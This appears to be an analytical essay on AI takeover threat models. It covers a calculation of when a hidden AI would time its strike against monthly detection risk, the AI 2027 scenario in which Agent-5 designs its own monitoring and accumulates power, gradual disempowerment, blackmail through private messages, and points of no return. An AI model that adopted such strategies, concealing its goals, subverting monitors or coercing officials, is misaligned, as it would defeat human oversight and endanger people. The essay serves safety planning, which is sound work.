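Suppose people have a 5 percent chance each month of catching an AI that plans to take control. If waiting a month would raise its chance of success from 60 to 70 percent, it should wait, because even with the risk of being caught, its chance would be 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5 percent. If waiting would raise its chance only from 90 to 92 percent, it should act now, because the risk of being caught would reduce that 92 percent to 0.95 × 0.92, or 87.4 percent. So it would act while it still had a one in ten chance of failing.

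IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that an AI could wait much longer because it does not age. Staying hidden that long requires very poor monitoring. If the risk of detection is 5 percent a month, an AI has about one chance in 220,000 of staying hidden for twenty years. If the monthly risk is 0.1 percent, its chance is 79 percent.

### The turning point in AI 2027

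AI 2027 is a scenario that former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, loses control of its models.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Researchers find signs that the model Agent-4 is working against them | Go back to an older model |
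| October 2027 | A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | Change their minds |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests | Refuse to give it more autonomy |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises senior officials and could attempt a coup | Probably still "pull the plug" |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's computing power and has subverted the monitoring | Approve its major decisions, which they almost always do |

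The turning point comes in December 2027, "probably the last month" in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their own future. Nothing dramatic happens that month. Agent-5 decides against a coup because people could probably still stop it, and instead gains power by giving good advice and trading favours. According to Knowt's study notes, *AI 2027*, this ending leads to human extinction in 2030 through the release of a biological weapon.

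The scenario illustrates the single-date view but is not evidence that events would go this way. It compares predicting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that Kokotajlo has also moved his forecast later, because he now expects AI systems to take longer to learn to code autonomously.

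### A slow loss and a sudden break

In the second half of Christiano's article, people lose control abruptly. Some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake, and they behave well as long as doing so gains them more. Eventually people depend on so many automated systems that they could not recover if many failed together. Then a war or a serious cyberattack makes a few systems fail or turn on people, which adds to the disorder, and others follow. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in much the same way, as small disruptions that weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe.

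A reader objected that the most influential AI systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe. The world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that is unlikely because the leaders have no way to coordinate. Another reader pointed to China's Warlord Era in the early twentieth century, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without much coordination. The example shows that a state can lose control of many commanders at once without a conspiracy. But China then had many rulers, so it is a poor model for a takeover by a single AI.

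The researcher Carl Shulman objected instead that Christiano's wording led readers to think the scenarios involved no armed robots taking over the world. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year, and that the slow phase could look brief to an onlooker. Zvi Mowshowitz likewise warns in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" means gradual only compared with the usual takeover stories.

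The two views are therefore closer than their names suggest. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* said in an online discussion of the paper that he was interested in the gradual process partly because he thinks it makes a takeover more likely. For example, if AI systems already run most of an army's logistics, they need less of an advantage to defeat it.

### One AI or several

Bostrom's scenario is most plausible if one AI is far ahead of all others. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the observation that several American companies are close together in AI development, and gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind.

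Whether a month's lead is enough depends on how fast AI improves itself. In AI 2027, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027. At that speed, a month's lead equals about four years of research at the earlier pace, which might be enough to win a war. If AI only doubled the pace of research, a month's lead would equal two months, and rivals would have time to respond.

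With several AI systems of similar strength, the result could be a patchwork of AI-controlled and human-controlled states. Shulman imagined AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robot army stayed under human control, with the two kinds of state then coexisting. Such a takeover would have no single date, just as the Syrian government's takeover of the areas Assad never held has none, and a graded map would describe it well.

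### What an AI would need from people

Guerrillas need villagers to feed them, hide them and tell them who is helping the government. This slows them down, because they have to win over or frighten one village after another, and it gives each villager information they could pass to the government.

An AI system needs electricity and chips, and its opponents keep paying for both as long as they find it useful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no sympathisers and ran at OpenAI's expense. But OpenAI could shut them down, much as an army could starve guerrillas who relied on it for all their food.

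An AI trying to hide needs a gap in the monitoring more than it needs friendly neighbours. In AI 2027, Agent-5 designs much of the system meant to monitor it. It also learns about people by reading the company's messages and email rather than from informers. An AI with access to private messages could blackmail an official in a ministry that humans still ran, much as the paramilitaries in Barrancabermeja reached people in neighbourhoods they did not control.

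Informers can still exist. In the scenario, an older model's tests help expose Agent-4, worried researchers write a memo, and a whistleblower gives it to the press. The committee votes to continue despite the warning, mainly because a Chinese competitor is two months behind. Better monitoring would have helped only if it had changed two committee members' votes.

An AI would therefore need far fewer willing collaborators than an insurgency does. It would still need a great deal of human labour, which people could supply without taking its side.

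### Copies, chips and electricity

Distance and terrain slow an army, and even the Taliban's rapid advance in 2021 took months. An AI can copy itself to another continent in minutes or hours, but each copy needs chips to run on. In AI 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at 50 times human speed, which equals the thinking time of 15 million people. But they make research only about 50 times faster, because they have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

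Other limits are physical. pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes asking what materials each route to domination requires and how long an attacker would need. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium and a biological weapon needs a laboratory, but a cyberweapon needs only a computer. This suggests that AI systems could seize networks well before they could hold land.

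An AI would also need industry to keep power. If 5 percent of its chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, it would have only 60 percent of its computers left after a decade. In a comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a reader expects the AI systems to build their own chip and memory factories once people allow it. In his view, control changes hands when the AI side has enough military power to stop anyone from taking those resources back.

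People may also be slow to put AI to work. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" between the arrival of AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge jobs and the time when AI does half of them. It gives a 25 percent chance that the gap is under three years and a 50 percent chance that it is under ten. A long gap would slow the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, but an AI inside one leading company would not have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

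These limits would probably delay open AI rule more than they would delay the point at which people can no longer prevent it. An AI that depends on power-station workers has a strong reason not to attack them. It can encourage people to build more power stations, robots and chip factories, as Agent-5's advice does, until it no longer needs human workers. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, Christiano described people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". He said people could not undo this later because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want them to.

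### Three dates

Three dates in a takeover can be years apart: when people can no longer reverse the outcome, when the new rulers are visibly in charge, and when the last resistance ends.

| Case | Outcome no longer reversible | New rulers visibly in charge | Last resistance ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | Disputed: perhaps the Doha agreement of February 2020, or Biden's announcement of April 2021 | 15 August 2021 | 6 September 2021, for organised resistance |
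| Syria | Unknown | 8 December 2024, in the area Assad had held | Not by autumn 2026 |
| AI 2027 | Probably the end of December 2027 | After mid-2028 | 2030, according to Knowt |

Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the date that matters most is the point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who says we should focus on the time when we can still act, which may come well before the catastrophe.

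Kokotajlo gives three examples of how people could pass this point before any AI rules them:

- A company still has a dangerous AI safely contained, but its competitors will soon release their own and there is no time to persuade them not to.
- AI makes so much money that political opposition blocks every attempt to slow it down.
- AI-powered propaganda has divided the public so badly that no government will take the risk seriously.

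A graded measure would miss all three. People could still enter every data centre, stop any AI process and give orders that courts and soldiers obeyed, so every unit could be in zone 1. The measure would accurately record the visible takeover that followed, as networks, companies and armies moved towards zone 5, and the last pockets of human control, but by then it would be too late for the warning to be useful.

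The same thing happens in AI 2027. A shutdown test run by outsiders in December 2027 would probably have worked, which fits zone 2. But a rating shows who would win a contest over a unit today. The point of no return depends on what happens next, which in December includes how fast Agent-5 is improving and whether officials who rely on it would ever agree to switch it off.

The point of no return also depends on whose ability to act is in question. OpenBrain's safety researchers lose theirs in October, when the committee outvotes them, but the committee could still act for about two more months. The point of no return may also not fall on a single day. Kokotajlo accepts that people might lose influence over several years, and that this might already have begun. Suppose the chance that a determined effort would succeed falls from 90 percent to 70, 40, 15 and then 5 over five successive years.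 The point of no return is in the third year if it means a chance below 50 percent, and in the fifth if it means a chance below 10 percent. A completion date based on a control share also depends on the threshold chosen.

### Acting before a date nobody can see

A sceptic could reply that a point of no return cannot guide decisions if people can recognise it only in hindsight. No official can write a rule that takes effect a month before it. The idea is also hard to test, because only a successful reversal could disprove a claim that the point has already passed. A graded measure is more practical because a company can agree in advance to stop when, say, two surprise shutdown tests fail.

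That is a good objection to using the point of no return as a trigger, but people can still plan around a date they know only roughly. Kokotajlo introduced the idea partly to help people choose careers. Suppose one research project would be worth 100 and take five years, while another would be worth 50 and take one. If the first has a 30 percent chance of being finished before the point of no return and the second has a 90 percent chance, their expected values are 30 and 45, so the shorter project is the better choice.

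People can also try to postpone the date without knowing when it is. In a later interview, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo discusses a decision that an American president might face in 2028 or 2029 about slowing AI development through a deal with China. His first principle for such a deal is to gain time. One of the smaller steps he lists is limiting how companies use their computing power, for instance by reserving 80 percent for serving customers and 20 percent for research and development.

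Setting a trigger early enough on a graded measure requires some idea of which levels are dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking figures such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. But they list identifying the tipping points beyond which human influence is critically weakened as an open research question. Until researchers can identify those points, a cautious trigger would have to go off while most things still looked fine. In the AI 2027 scenario, people spend the last month in which they could still keep control enjoying a booming economy, friendlier politics and new apps on every phone.
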